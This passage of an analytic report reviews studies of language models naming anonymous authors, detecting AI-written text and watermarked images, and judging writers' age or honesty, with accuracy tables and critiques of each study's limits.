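where n is the number of problems, n_c the number of correct answers and n_u the number left unanswered. The second term credits each unanswered problem at the rate n_c/n, the share of all problems that the system got right.

Suppose a test has 100 problems, and a system can do no better than toss a coin on 20 of them. It gets 65 of the other 80 right.

| What the system does | Right | Wrong | Unanswered | c@1 |
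|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses on the hard 20 | 75 | 25 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Leaves the hard 20 blank | 65 | 15 | 20 | 0.78 |
| Leaves all 100 blank | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

In the second row, the 20 blanks earn 20 × 65/100 = 13 points, for a total of 78 out of 100. Guessing on the same problems earns 10 points. A system that answers nothing gets no credit, because it has shown no ability on any problem.

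In this example, the system does better by leaving the 20 problems blank whenever it would get fewer than 65% of them right. So the rule works much like the confidence threshold that Kalai and colleagues proposed, with t = 0.65.

PAN's *Authorship Verification 2023* (2023) still used c@1, alongside four other measures. The score gave entrants a reason to build systems that identify pairs of texts they cannot decide. *O2D2* (2021) describes a system with a separate component for this, which scored 95% on c@1 in the 2021 competition.

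### From wrong novelists to Kelsey Piper

Adewumi, Habib and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitations of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, cut ten classic books into 400-word passages and asked three open models who wrote each one. They checked a sample of the answers, up to 162 per book. The best model, Mixtral 8x7B, named Jane Austen for all 162 passages from *Pride and Prejudice*. For 486 passages from three novels by the eighteenth-century writer Tobias Smollett, it named him for 87, named someone else for 381, and gave no name for 18. Gemma-7B, the weakest model overall, attributed none of these passages to Smollett, but it gave no name for 269 of them and so made far fewer false attributions than Mixtral.

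The models did better on books that Wikipedia mentions more often. Wikipedia had 1,588 mentions of *Pride and Prejudice* and 30 of Smollett's *Roderick Random*. The novels had been online for years, so a model that answered correctly may only have remembered the passage rather than recognised the style. All three models are long out of date.

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper avoided that problem by testing models on her own unpublished drafts, as she describes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument. Claude Opus 4.7 named her from 125 words of a column about a foreign television series. ChatGPT guessed Matt Yglesias and Gemini guessed Scott Alexander, two other well-known writers. Claude also named her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay that was 15 years old. She had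 turned off the features that could reveal her identity, and a friend got the same result for the column on his own computer.

Piper wrote that Claude's explanations were often "absolute nonsense". One was that the film in her review was a famous favourite among effective altruists, which she doubted. In this case Claude's answer was right but its reasons were bad, so a reader who judged the answer by those reasons would have rejected it.

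Piper also tried passages from friends who publish little under their own names. Claude failed to identify them, but some of its wrong answers were people in the same circle. Given one friend's messages from a group chat, it named two other members of the group. She suspects that friends pick up each other's writing habits. An outsider would take such a name for the right answer, or at least for a very good lead.

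A few other writers repeated the test. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that Tom Chivers succeeded with a passage from his 2019 book, though the book may have been in Claude's training data. The blogger Stevens, in *Claude knows who you are*, used new paragraphs about a jiu-jitsu move, a subject he had hardly ever written about. Claude named him reliably, even though it said it did not know who he was. These writers chose their own samples and reported successes, so their results show that Claude can identify authors but not how often it fails.

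### Testing models on 18,677 texts

Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report the missing error rates in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*. (They also test whether models can tell human from machine writing.) They gave five models one text at a time, without web access, a list of candidates or samples of anyone's writing. To rule out memorised answers, they chose reviews whose authorship had never been public and texts published after 22 September 2026. The training data of the strongest model, Claude Fable 5.2, ends in June 2026.

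The largest set contains 15,136 reviews that 3,342 researchers wrote for ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. One of the paper's authors, Hal Daumé III, had been a programme co-chair there. He ran this part alone so that his colleagues never saw the reviews.

The table gives the percentage of texts for which each model named the right person. For the research papers, any of the co-authors counted.

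| Texts | Number | Fable 5.2 | Opus 5.5 | Gemini 4 Argon | GPT-6.1 Sol | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICML 2020 reviews | 15,136 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 37.7 | 22.3 | 5.4 |
| Private reviews by six researchers | 398 | 56.0 | 41.2 | 40.7 | 9.3 | 2.5 |
| New research papers | 120 | 46.2 | 34.7 | 31.7 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| New stories | 206 | 32.0 | 19.9 | 18.7 | 22.8 | 2.4 |
| New Reddit comments | 1,258 | 31.1 | 16.8 | 10.0 | 5.2 | 5.3 |
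| New public reviews from 47 journals | 1,559 | 21.4 | 15.2 | 16.9 | 13.0 | 5.7 |

The ICML figure allows for small differences in names, such as a missing middle name. With exact matching, it drops to 50.2%, which is still remarkable for an open-set question.

The 55% is for ICML reviewers, who are mostly researchers with papers of their own online, in a field that language models know well, so it is not the chance of naming an arbitrary person. On journal reviews from other disciplines, Fable 5.2 named the reviewer 21% of the time. AI-generated reviews explain part of that gap. Pangram's detector labelled about half of the journal reviews AI-generated, and without those the figure is 39%. On Reddit, heavy posters are easier to recognise and also write more comments, so the average is 31% over comments but 24% over users.

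One of the twelve authors works at Pangram and another at Google DeepMind, and the study includes both companies' products. This gives little reason to doubt the main result, since Google's model came well behind Anthropic's and the ICML figure does not use Pangram's labels. A more serious limit is that outsiders cannot repeat the ICML test, because the reviews are confidential.

### Which clues the models used

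Few reviewers cite their own work, but those who do are easy to name. Of the 1,559 journal reviews, 106 contained a self-citation. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 80% of those and 17% of the rest, so most of its correct identifications came from reviews without a self-citation.

A model could also do well just by knowing who works on what. To check this, the researchers gave Opus 5.5 only the topics of 34 new papers and asked it to name two people who work on each. It named one of the authors for 12% of the papers when given five keywords, and for 53% when given the title and abstract. When it read the full text and judged who wrote it, it was right for 76%. Topic therefore accounts for much of the success on papers but very little of the success on reviews. Opus identified the right reviewer only 2% of the time from the reviewed paper's title and abstract, compared with 28% from the review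 itself.

When another model rewrote the texts to disguise their style but keep their meaning, Opus's accuracy at naming the author fell from 41% to about 16% on the private reviews. On papers it fell only from 35% to 31%, presumably because the subject matter still helped identify the author.

Models often combine several clues. One journal reviewer described himself as "primarily a wellbeing researcher", took a specialist's position on a debate in economics, and used British spelling with slightly foreign syntax. Fable 5.2 cited all of these clues and named him correctly, with a stated confidence of 27%.

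Longer texts were easier to attribute. Fable 5.2 named the writer of 14% of the 29 stories under 500 words and 43% of the 30 stories over 4,000 words. Those groups are small, and some of the difference may come from who wrote the stories, since a writer's fame matters far more than length. The model correctly attributed all 34 stories by writers with more than 10,000 ratings on Goodreads, a book review site, but only 4% of stories by writers with no profile there.

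The researchers also gave a model only a person's name or username and asked it to rate how familiar the person was, from 0 to 3. Fable 5.2 identified none of the ICML reviewers it rated 0, but it named the right reviewer for 76% of the reviews by those it rated 3. On Reddit, Opus 5.5's ratings predicted which accounts it could identify with an AUC of 0.89, compared with 0.78 for how much an account had posted in the past year.

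### Where the skill ends

The researchers ran Fable 5.2 five times on the Reddit comments. It identified the author correctly all five times for 93% of the 96 comments by users it knew best, but for only one of the 281 comments (0.4%) by users it did not know.

An ideal system would give no name for nearly all of those 281. Yet across all the texts, Fable 5.2 withheld a name only 6.9% of the time, counting refusals and requests that Anthropic's own filters blocked. Fable 5.2 was partly following instructions, because it had been told to give its "best answer even when you are unsure".

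A comparison in the paper helps show how much this matters. The researchers also tried simply asking who wrote the text, using 500 reviews and 500 Reddit comments. The c@1 scores below are calculated from their counts.

| Texts and prompt | Right name | Wrong name | No name | c@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, "best answer" prompt | 134 | 308 | 58 | 0.30 |
| Reviews, plain question | 128 | 166 | 206 | 0.36 |
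| Reddit, "best answer" prompt | 181 | 299 | 20 | 0.38 |
| Reddit, plain question | 157 | 139 | 204 | 0.44 |

The plain question cut the number of wrong names roughly in half and lost only a few right ones. Evidently, Fable 5.2 can recognize many of the texts whose author it is unlikely to name correctly. The two prompts differed in other ways too, so the "best answer" instruction may not explain the whole effect. Even with the plain question, more than half of the names Fable 5.2 gave for reviews were wrong.

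Fable 5.2's stated confidence is even more informative. On the public texts, it reported a confidence of 25% or more for a quarter of its answers, and 87% of those were right, which implies that only about 7% of the rest were. Only 0.3% of all its answers named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more. Fable 5.2 is badly calibrated because its confidence is far too low when it does recognise someone, but that confidence still separates right answers from wrong ones very well.

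That does not carry over to other models. At the same 25% cut-off, Opus 5.5 was right 76% of the time, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.1 Sol a little over half the time, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 7% of the time. DeepSeek had the highest average confidence, at 43%.

The 87% also may not carry over to other writers, because it depends on the base rate, which here is the share of texts by writers familiar to the model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives a confident name for 60% of texts by familiar writers, and 90% of those names are right. For texts by unfamiliar writers, it gives a confident name 3% of the time, always wrongly. If half of 1,000 texts were by familiar writers, the model would give 315 confident names, of which 270, or 86%, would be right. If only 20 of the 1,000 were by familiar writers, the same model, with the same confidence, would give about 41 names, of which about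 11, or 26%, would be right.

Asking several times helps somewhat, because a name that changes from run to run may well be wrong. Fable 5.2 gave the same name in all five runs for 404 of 1,240 Reddit comments. That name was right for 310 of them but wrong for the other 94.

### Familiarity as a check

When Fable 5.2 names a text's author, the reliability of its answer depends largely on how much of the true author's work it saw in training. Users often cannot check this because they do not know who the true author is.

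A user could ask the model how familiar it is with the person it named, but high familiarity is weak support for that name. Desai and colleagues' results on familiarity make this check look promising, but they asked about the true author, whose name they had. A user has only the name the model has just given. If an unknown person wrote the text and the model names a well-known columnist, it will truthfully report high familiarity with the columnist. Something close to this happened to Piper's friends when Claude attributed their messages to her or to another friend.

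A low familiarity rating is more useful as a warning. Opus 5.5 named the right user for 4% of the Reddit comments by people it rated in the lower half of the scale, and 44% of those by people it rated in the upper half. But even this warning is sometimes false. Claude named Stevens while stating that it did not know him. Gemini 4 Argon named the right user for 126 Reddit comments, and 70 of these came from accounts it had rated in the lower half, so anyone who discarded the answers with low ratings would have lost most of the correct ones.

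The familiarity check works best when there is a complete list of candidates and nobody has yet asked the model for a name. Suppose a manager wants to know which of four employees wrote an anonymous complaint. If none of the four is familiar to the model, there is little point in asking it to recognise one from memory. It is worse if only one is familiar, perhaps because she writes a popular blog. The model may well pick her because hers is the only style it can recognise, and the familiarity check would then seem to confirm the choice.

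In verification, the investigator supplies the known texts, so the comparison does not depend on what was in a model's training data. Anyone can check the length, language and subject of those texts, and an expert can look up how well the method did on similar material. But the results of Kiefer and colleagues suggest that the comparison will also often be wrong if the complaint is only 25 words long.

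## Deciding whether AI produced a text or image

In May 2023, an instructor at Texas A&M University–Commerce who suspected his students of using ChatGPT asked the chatbot whether it had written their work. In an email to the class, part of which Kotaku published, he said he had pasted everyone's last three assignments into ChatGPT twice. He gave a zero to any work that ChatGPT responded both times that it had written. He gave the whole class an "X", meaning incomplete, and offered a new assignment to anyone unhappy with the result.

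By late 2026, the best chatbots could tell human prose from machine prose about as well as the best commercial detector. But the instructor was relying on a chatbot's memory of what it had written, and chatbots still have no such memory.

### Why ChatGPT claimed the papers

Chatting with a language model does not change its weights (the numbers it learned in training), so they contain no record of earlier conversations. The blogger n8programs explains in *AI Has an Eye for AI* that models have no memory of producing a text, so ChatGPT could only guess from the style. Asking twice added little because the same model was guessing again from the same words.

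It was a natural mistake, since human authors do recognise their own work. According to n8programs, an assistant professor at the University of San Francisco recommended the same method to her colleagues and later wrote a blog post about how many false positives it gave.

According to Plagiarism Today's *Professor Falsely Accuses Students of ChatGPT Plagiarism*, Reddit users asked ChatGPT whether it had written the Texas instructor's email to the students and the abstract of his doctoral dissertation, and it said yes to both. These two screenshots can't be used to estimate an error rate, because people post the ones that support their point, but they show that a "yes" from ChatGPT was poor grounds for giving a student a zero.

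According to early news reports, the whole class had failed and several students could not graduate. The university said nobody failed the class or missed graduation because of the dispute. Some students received a temporary grade of "X" while the instructor worked through their papers with them. Several were soon cleared, several others chose to write the new assignment, and one admitted to using ChatGPT in the course, though apparently not for the final paper.

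### Three questions that people run together

The questions "Did you write this?", "Did any AI write this?" and "Did AI supply the ideas, or only the words?" can have different answers for the same essay.

A model without records can answer "Did you write this?" only by recognising its developer's style. Some models are now good at this. Desai and colleagues asked five models to name the source of stories, news articles and op-eds written by 34 models. Claude Opus 5.5 named the right company for 98% of the texts from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, but for only 20% of those from eight other developers. It attributed nearly all the texts by Kimi K3, a Chinese model, to Claude. It never named the exact model for any text from the 24 models released in 2026. A student who asks Claude whether it wrote an essay that Kimi produced could easily get a false "yes".

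"Did any AI write this?" is easier, because the answer doesn't depend on telling Claude from Kimi. Most detectors try to answer this one.

Desai and colleagues define ideas as whatever the author decided to say, including the claims, events and organisation, and prose as the wording. If a student gets an outline from a chatbot but writes every sentence alone, the ideas are AI and the prose is human. One of their test stories, about a lantern and a firefly, had AI ideas and human prose. Claude Fable 5.2 put the AI share of its ideas at 90%, citing stock choices and a stated moral, and the AI share of its prose at 10%, citing slips such as "mistook greatness with size".

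Fable 5.2 recognised AI ideas in 98% of such stories, GPT-6.1 Sol in 72% and Gemini 4 Carbon in 62%. The sample was only 50 stories, all short fiction from one dataset, so these figures are not a reliable guide to student essays.

### Trained detectors and prompted chatbots

A trained detector learns from texts labelled "human" or "AI", as Pangram's did from its matched pairs, and gives each new text a score. Its developers choose a cut-off, and the detector labels any text that scores above it "AI". Lowering the cut-off catches more AI text but also causes more human writing to be labelled "AI".

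A prompted chatbot is a general model given instructions, and anything it has learned about AI-generated prose comes mostly from its training data. Early chatbots were trained on little of it. The web now contains a great deal, and Desai and colleagues cite an estimate that 31% of the text in filtered web data from August 2026 was AI-generated.

An experiment by the blogger n8programs supports this explanation. Given 100 passages, half of them written by humans, GPT-4 labelled 52 correctly, no better than chance. After seeing four human and four AI examples, it labelled 85% correctly. So GPT-4 could learn the distinction quickly but hadn't learned it in training. Pangram, which sells AI detectors, paid for the computing, and its chief executive suggested the idea. But the blogger's main finding, that ordinary chatbots have become good at this task, is unlikely to help Pangram's sales.

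The wording of the prompt also matters, at least for ideas. When Desai and colleagues asked GPT-6.1 Sol a bare question about who had the ideas, it wrongly attributed human ideas to AI 22.9% of the time. Adding definitions, structured reasoning and a joint question about prose and ideas reduced this to 2.2%. The same changes barely affected the false positive rate for prose, which went from 3.4% to 3.3%.

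Chatbots can explain their verdicts, which most trained detectors cannot. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) points out that a plagiarism checker can show the copied source, but an AI detector returns only a label and a score, with nothing to check them against. A chatbot's explanation doesn't provide such a source either. When Desai and colleagues compared explanations of the same text by pairs of leading models, the models agreed on who wrote the prose for about 97% of documents, but agreed much less often on the deciding evidence.

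### Accuracy from 2024 to 2026

Desai and colleagues tested 72 models on a sample of 860 documents, using the same prompt for each. GPT-4o, from August 2024, scored 55% on prose, where guessing would score 50%. A December 2025 version of GPT-5.2 scored 75%, and Fable 5.2 scored 94% in November 2026.

These scores give equal weight to each combination of human or AI prose and ideas. If every document counts equally, Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, got 30.5% right, while a program that always answered "human" would have got 32%. ChatGPT's mistake in Texas was to say "yes" when asked about human work, so weak models can mistake human work for AI work or the reverse.

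The researchers ran ten models on all 36,427 documents, which come from 24 public datasets of essays, news, fiction, peer reviews and other writing. The table shows the percentage of documents that four of these models and Pangram's detector each labelled correctly.

| System | Fully human (11,689) | Human prose, AI ideas (50) | Fully AI (16,149) | AI prose, human ideas (8,539) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
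| Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.7 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 81.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 99.3 | 100.0 | 98.6 | 82.4 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.0 | 96.0 | 98.9 | 83.3 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 96.8 | 70.0 | 93.4 | 62.5 |
| Pangram 4.1 | 99.9 | 96.0 | 96.7 | not scored |

The researchers measured false positives on only the 9,687 English documents they trusted to be human-written. Carbon wrongly flagged one of these and Pangram flagged none, which is too few errors to rank the two. DeepSeek wrongly flagged 2.15%, or about 208 documents, so the claim that chatbots can detect AI text is true of only some current chatbots.

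The figure of one in 9,687 excludes 2,002 documents. Carbon's 99.7% accuracy on all the human documents implies roughly 35 errors, nearly all of them among those 2,002. The researchers excluded everything not in English, because they suspected machine translation, along with web pages that contained AI-written summaries or translated spam. If they were right, many of the apparent errors were correct detections. But an editor who receives manuscripts in Spanish can't assume that Carbon's false positive rate is one in 9,687.

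Public datasets may also have been in the models' training data. To check this, the researchers tested models on 1,000 American news articles and op-eds from 10 and 11 November 2026, after all of those models had been released. Pangram labelled 812 of the articles human. Carbon flagged 0.5% of those (four articles) as AI, nearly fifty times its rate on the older texts, while Fable 5.2 flagged 1.8% and DeepSeek 20.6%. Of the two leading models, Carbon also flagged fewer of the 188 articles that Pangram labelled AI, at 78% compared with Fable's 95%.

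Nobody knows who wrote these articles. The test treated Pangram's labels as correct, so it measures agreement with Pangram, not accuracy. Either Carbon or Pangram could have mislabeled the four articles.

The researchers also tested whether the models relied on dates, since ChatGPT can't have written a text from 2015. Opus 5.5 did sometimes cite dates as evidence. But when the researchers changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, Carbon, Opus and Sol each changed at most four verdicts on prose, about as many as when the researchers reran the original prompt.

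### Audits of commercial detectors

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested three commercial detectors, including Pangram and GPTZero, and an older open-source one. They collected 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, blogs, reviews, résumés and novels, and had four AI models write matching versions. Pangram's AUC, a measure on which 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, was at least 0.998 for every genre and model. GPTZero's fell to 0.96 for some short reviews, and the open-source detector often did no better than chance.

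They also propose that institutions set a "policy cap", a maximum false positive rate, and then see how much AI text each detector catches within it. Only Pangram met a cap of 0.5% without missing much more AI text. This is a sensible way to choose a detector, because the institution must decide before seeing any results how many false accusations it will tolerate.

The audit may somewhat overstate how well the detectors work. For some results, Jabarian and Imas chose each detector's cut-off using the same passages they scored it on. Also, about half the human passages came from novels published before 2000, which probably resemble chatbot prose less than contemporary short stories do.

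A 2026 test by the research group Epoch AI used more recent writing, with human passages from authors who had a substantial body of freely available work published before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the 495 human passages as AI and Originality.ai flagged 19, or 3.8%, according to The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. All three detectors caught nearly all the text that models wrote from simple prompts, but missed considerably more when a model imitated a particular author, especially in scientific writing. These misses make a "human" label weaker evidence when the writer has a reason to hide AI use, but they don't make an "AI" label less reliable.

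Some people are also good at detecting AI-generated text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, hired annotators to label 300 articles. The majority vote of five annotators who frequently used language models was wrong about only one. Spotting "tells" can therefore work, but nobody had measured the accuracy of the people who accused Jamir Nazir on social media.

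### Lightly edited text

All the leading models in the table do worst on AI prose with human ideas. Some of these errors are real failures, but many may result from the definition used.

Desai and colleagues count any human text that has passed through a language model as AI prose, however light the edit. In one dataset, the lightest edits change a median of 2% of the words. If someone writes a 1,000-word essay and a chatbot changes 20 words, the correct answer under this definition is "AI". A model that answers "human" is marked wrong, although most teachers would agree with it. Pangram's detector labels text "AI-assisted" only when the editing passes a threshold. The two definitions give different right answers for the same document, so the researchers did not score Pangram on this group.

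Heavier editing is also hard to classify. According to n8programs, the statistician Adam Kucharski asked GPT-5.5 to "improve" ten of his own stories, and Claude then changed its verdict from human to AI on five of them. The five changed verdicts are not obviously more or less correct than the other five. In a study of academic papers from June 2026, Pangram detected AI use in 37 of 40 papers that mixed human and machine writing, according to NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026). That is useful to a journal that bans all AI use, but less useful to one that allows AI to correct grammar.

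Even an institution with a clear rule about AI help therefore has to find out how a detector labels texts written with the kinds of help the rule allows.

### Non-native and regional writers

Early detectors often mislabelled writing by non-native English speakers as AI-generated. In 2023, Liang and colleagues tested seven detectors on essays written for TOEFL, a test of English as a foreign language, and on essays by American eighth-graders. *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025) reports that the detectors labelled more than half of the TOEFL essays AI-generated but made almost no mistakes on the eighth-graders' essays. One detector flagged nearly 98% of the TOEFL essays, according to Mikros.

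The likely cause was perplexity, a measure of how hard a text is for a language model to predict. Machine text tends to be predictable, and so does the writing of someone with a small vocabulary. Liang and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT change the essays' vocabulary. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after ChatGPT enriched their word choice, and more of the American essays after it simplified theirs.

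The detection company Turnitin replied that its detector showed a significant difference between native and non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum. A company's report on its own product deserves some caution, but the claim is plausible because short texts give any detector less evidence.

Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, compared academic manuscripts by non-native speakers before and after professional editing. One of the three researchers is employed by the editing company that supplied the 135,389 manuscript pairs. On manuscripts from before ChatGPT, the false positive rates of 13 public detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Editing by a native speaker lowered the rate for the detector MAGE from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT from 25.2% to 31.6%.

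This shows how badly some freely available detectors work on academic prose at their default settings. It is weaker evidence of bias against non-native writers, because the study has no papers by native speakers for comparison. A detector that flags every manuscript both before and after editing is probably useless on anyone's academic writing. The 13 detectors also did not include Pangram, GPTZero or any of the large chatbots.

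The newest results for English learners are much better. The human texts in Desai and colleagues' corpus include 657 essays by people learning English. Carbon flagged one text in the whole English set, so at most one of these essays, and Pangram flagged none. Even with no errors in 657 essays, the true error rate could be as high as about 0.5%, but it is very unlikely to be close to the 2023 figures.

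A Trinidadian novelist may be a native speaker whose English differs from the American and British prose that fills most datasets, so detectors' results on English learners are a poor guide to how they would classify his work. Pangram flagged none of the Commonwealth prize's older winners as AI-written, which is some evidence that it doesn't mistake regional English for AI text, but few of those winners were from any one country.

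False accusations also affect how people write. The ghostwriter Sally McGraw told NPR that she began avoiding em dashes and leaving out commas after a prospective client told her several detectors had flagged her writing sample. She says she wrote the sample herself.

### Images and watermarks

A chatbot can identify some AI-generated images by checking for a hidden watermark. Google's image, audio and video generators embed one called SynthID, which software can detect. n8programs reports that when a user asks Gemini about a marked image, it replies that "most or all of this image was generated or edited using Google AI". The reply doesn't mention the watermark, so the user may think Gemini worked this out by examining the picture.

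When an image has no watermark, Gemini can only judge it by appearance, as any other chatbot would. Its success on watermarked images is no reason to trust that judgment. A missing watermark also does not show that a photograph is real, since another company's generator may have made it.

A detected watermark doesn't show whether a picture is an invented scene or a real photograph that someone retouched with Google's tools, because "generated or edited" covers both. A newspaper checking a picture of an explosion needs to know which it has, so it still has to find the original file or the photographer.

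The accuracy figures for text don't show how well a model can spot a fake photograph, because a model that recognises machine prose has learned patterns of wording. Someone who wants to use a chatbot to check photographs should first test it on real ones and on images from several generators, and count the results for watermarked images separately.

### Was Granta "just a few months early"?

Desai and colleagues write that Granta, which had asked Claude about Nazir's story, was not naive but "just a few months early". This view has considerable merit. They tested two models on 200 stories, some written by people and some by AI, all after the tested models' training data ended. Opus 5.5 correctly identified whether a story was human or AI writing 98.7% of the time, and GPT-6.1 Sol did so 96.5% of the time. An editor who asks Opus 5.5 about a story today is using a method with a measured and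 fairly good record on fiction.

Claude probably did better than blind guessing in May too. If Granta used the newest Claude model then available, it was Opus 4.7. In Desai and colleagues' sample of 860 documents, Opus 4.7 labelled the prose correctly in 84% of cases and Fable 5.2 in 92%. Some of Opus 4.7's errors must have been on lightly edited texts, so it may have done better than 84% on stories that were fully human or fully machine-made.

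But the publisher had none of these figures in May, so it could not know whether Claude's answer was more like Opus 5.5's on fiction or ChatGPT's in Texas. Anyone who calls Granta early concedes that it relied on the answer before the evidence existed.

The later figures do not justify the May answer, because they are for other models and a much more structured prompt. Claude's verdict that a human had not produced the story "unaided" is also not one of the labels that Desai and colleagues tested.

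Granta could have roughly estimated Claude's error rate within a day or two by testing it on a mix of the prize's winners from before ChatGPT and stories written by a chatbot. If Claude had flagged none of 50 old winners, its false positive rate would have been unlikely to exceed about 6%. Desai and colleagues later ran Opus 4.7 for about $32 per 1,000 documents, so the test would not have cost much.

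## Inferring age, honesty and emotion from words or faces

Desai and colleagues could measure how well models recognise machine-written text because they knew where most of their documents came from. A writer's age is about as easy to establish. Whether someone lied is harder to establish because it depends on what they believed. Psychologists still disagree about what would show that a person is angry.

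### Three answers about happiness

Three community-college students handwrote answers to an extra-credit question on a biology final: "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A 17-year-old boy began, "Happiness is a concept that has numerous interpretations depending on the person", and ended by saying he was content but unsure whether he was happy. A 28-year-old woman wrote that happiness comes from within and mentioned her roof, full belly, car and phone. A 45-year-old man wanted no worries and season tickets to the Vegas Golden Knights, an ice hockey team.

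In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Lee (2026) gave six models the three answers and a list of the writers' ages and sexes, and asked them to match each answer to its writer and state their confidence. Random matching would get a third right. In separate sessions, the models saw no list and had to estimate each writer's age. Lee counted an estimate for the 17-year-old boy as right if it was within three years of his age or was a range that included it.

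| Model | All matches right | Average confidence | Boy's answer right, with list | Boy's answer right, no list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 92% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 71% | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 50% | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 19% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 19% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 10% | 0% |

The three weakest models usually attributed the boy's answer to the 28-year-old woman. They seem to have associated formal, hedged writing with older people. GPT-4o got all three matches wrong in 24 of 42 sessions, compared with about 14 expected from random matching. Lee notes that formal writing and age often go together, so the same association might work tolerably well on ordinary texts. It fails for a teenager who writes formally because a teacher will read the answer.

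Information about the occasion had mixed effects. When Lee told the models that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", which was true, Fable 5's accuracy fell from 94% to 69%. When Lee told them that writers adapt to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84% and Fable 5 made no mistakes. But that hint more or less describes the trap, and someone who doesn't know the answer wouldn't know to give it. Neither change made a detectable difference to the three weakest models.

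The table's last column matters most to ordinary users, who rarely have a list of possible ages. Without the list, Fable 5's accuracy on the boy's answer fell from 92% to 26%, because much of its success had come from ruling out the other two writers.

All these percentages come from the same three texts, which the models saw repeatedly in different orders. Fable 5's 94% measures how consistently it solves one puzzle and is a poor guide to how often it would be right about a new writer. Lee also chose the texts because they run against stereotype, so a model that relies on stereotypes was bound to do badly. The texts cover one topic in one language, and Lee did not give the puzzle to any people, who might have done no better. The study is good evidence that current models can be badly wrong about age while sounding sure, but it can't show how often that happens.

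### Why confidence was no guide

When Fable 5.2 identified who wrote a text, its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones very well. In Lee's study, confidence was nearly useless for this. The correlation between a model's confidence and whether it was right, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, was 0.12 for Fable 5 and close to zero for Sol and DeepSeek. It was negative for Gemini, Grok and GPT-4o, so they were slightly more confident when they were wrong.

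Part of the explanation is probably that confidence has a different basis in each task. In author naming, a model has read a lot by some writers and nothing by others, so recognising a familiar writer gives it a reason to be confident. The models had no such knowledge of these three students, so their confidence could only reflect how well a text fitted their idea of a 17-year-old or a 45-year-old, and here that idea was often wrong.

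The study's design also matters. Desai and colleagues used thousands of texts, some much easier than others, so confidence could vary with difficulty. With three texts, the correlation mostly shows whether a model reported higher confidence in the sessions it happened to get right. Confidence might predict accuracy better on a mixture of easy and hard writers. That would probably still depend on the model, since DeepSeek's smaller V4.1 Flash was also confidently wrong about authors.

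After most sessions, Lee revealed the right answers and asked the model to explain its choices. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used a word such as "stereotype" or "stereotyping" in 68 of its 114 explanations and opened 108 of them by thanking the user. Fable 5 used such words in 18 of 96. A word count is a crude measure, and DeepSeek could not have learned from its mistakes, because each session started afresh. But it explained the error most insightfully and also made it most often. A chatbot's thoughtful apology for a mistake gives the user no reason to trust its next answer more.

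### What counts as a lie

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and wants someone else to believe. Checking the facts isn't enough to identify a lie, because an honest witness can be mistaken. Researchers usually create their own ground truth by asking some volunteers to lie and others to tell the truth.

*A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) reviews 289 reports from 25 years of research on programs that detect lies from a person's words. Only 36 of the reports used tasks in which researchers could verify each statement, such as describing an object or taking part in a mock crime. In another 110, researchers told people to lie or be honest but could not check what they then said. In 75, researchers inferred who was lying, for instance from court verdicts or the opinions of human raters. People are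 right only about 54% of the time when they judge whether someone is lying, according to research cited in *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2025). Raters are therefore a particularly bad source, because a program trained on their labels also learns their mistakes.

The programs averaged 74.4% accuracy, where guessing would score 50%. That is much better than unaided people and similar to trained people who score statements by hand, at around 70%. The 74.4% figure may be too high. Researchers tested only about a quarter of the programs on a separate dataset, where accuracy was nearly five percentage points lower. A quarter of the reports also relied on collections of hotel reviews in which the genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor and the fake ones from paid online workers. A program can score well on those by learning to distinguish travellers' writing from paid workers' writing instead of learning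 to detect lies.

In the review, language models did slightly worse than much simpler statistical methods. The search for studies ended in March 2025, so the review does not include the newest models.

Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested how well four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4o, could detect deception in 700 statements. Some were hotel reviews and opinions about friends, and others came from trials and from interviews with students who denied cheating. Each prompt summarised one of seven theories of deception, and half the prompts added passages from the research behind the theory. Across 39,200 judgments, the models were right 54.6% of the time, about as often as people are. The added passages made no difference to accuracy.

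The choice of theory mainly affected how suspicious the models were. They judged 32% of statements truthful when using a theory that honest people offer details others could check, and 88% when using one that stresses how honest most people are. Accuracy ranged only from 51% to 59% across the seven theories. A model with a theory of lying can explain its verdict in research terms even though it has almost no ability to tell who is lying.

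### A better score on a different question

A chatbot scored higher than that in *Lie detection and language models*, a test by the pseudonymous blogger Philosophy bear (2026). The test used transcripts of 80 people who each described someone they liked and someone they disliked, once truthfully and once falsely. GPT-5.6 Sol was given two statements by the same person, both favourable or both unfavourable, and had to pick the lie. It was right for 110 of 159 pairs, or 69%. People who watched single videos from the same collection were right 52% of the time, though picking the lie from a pair is an easier task.

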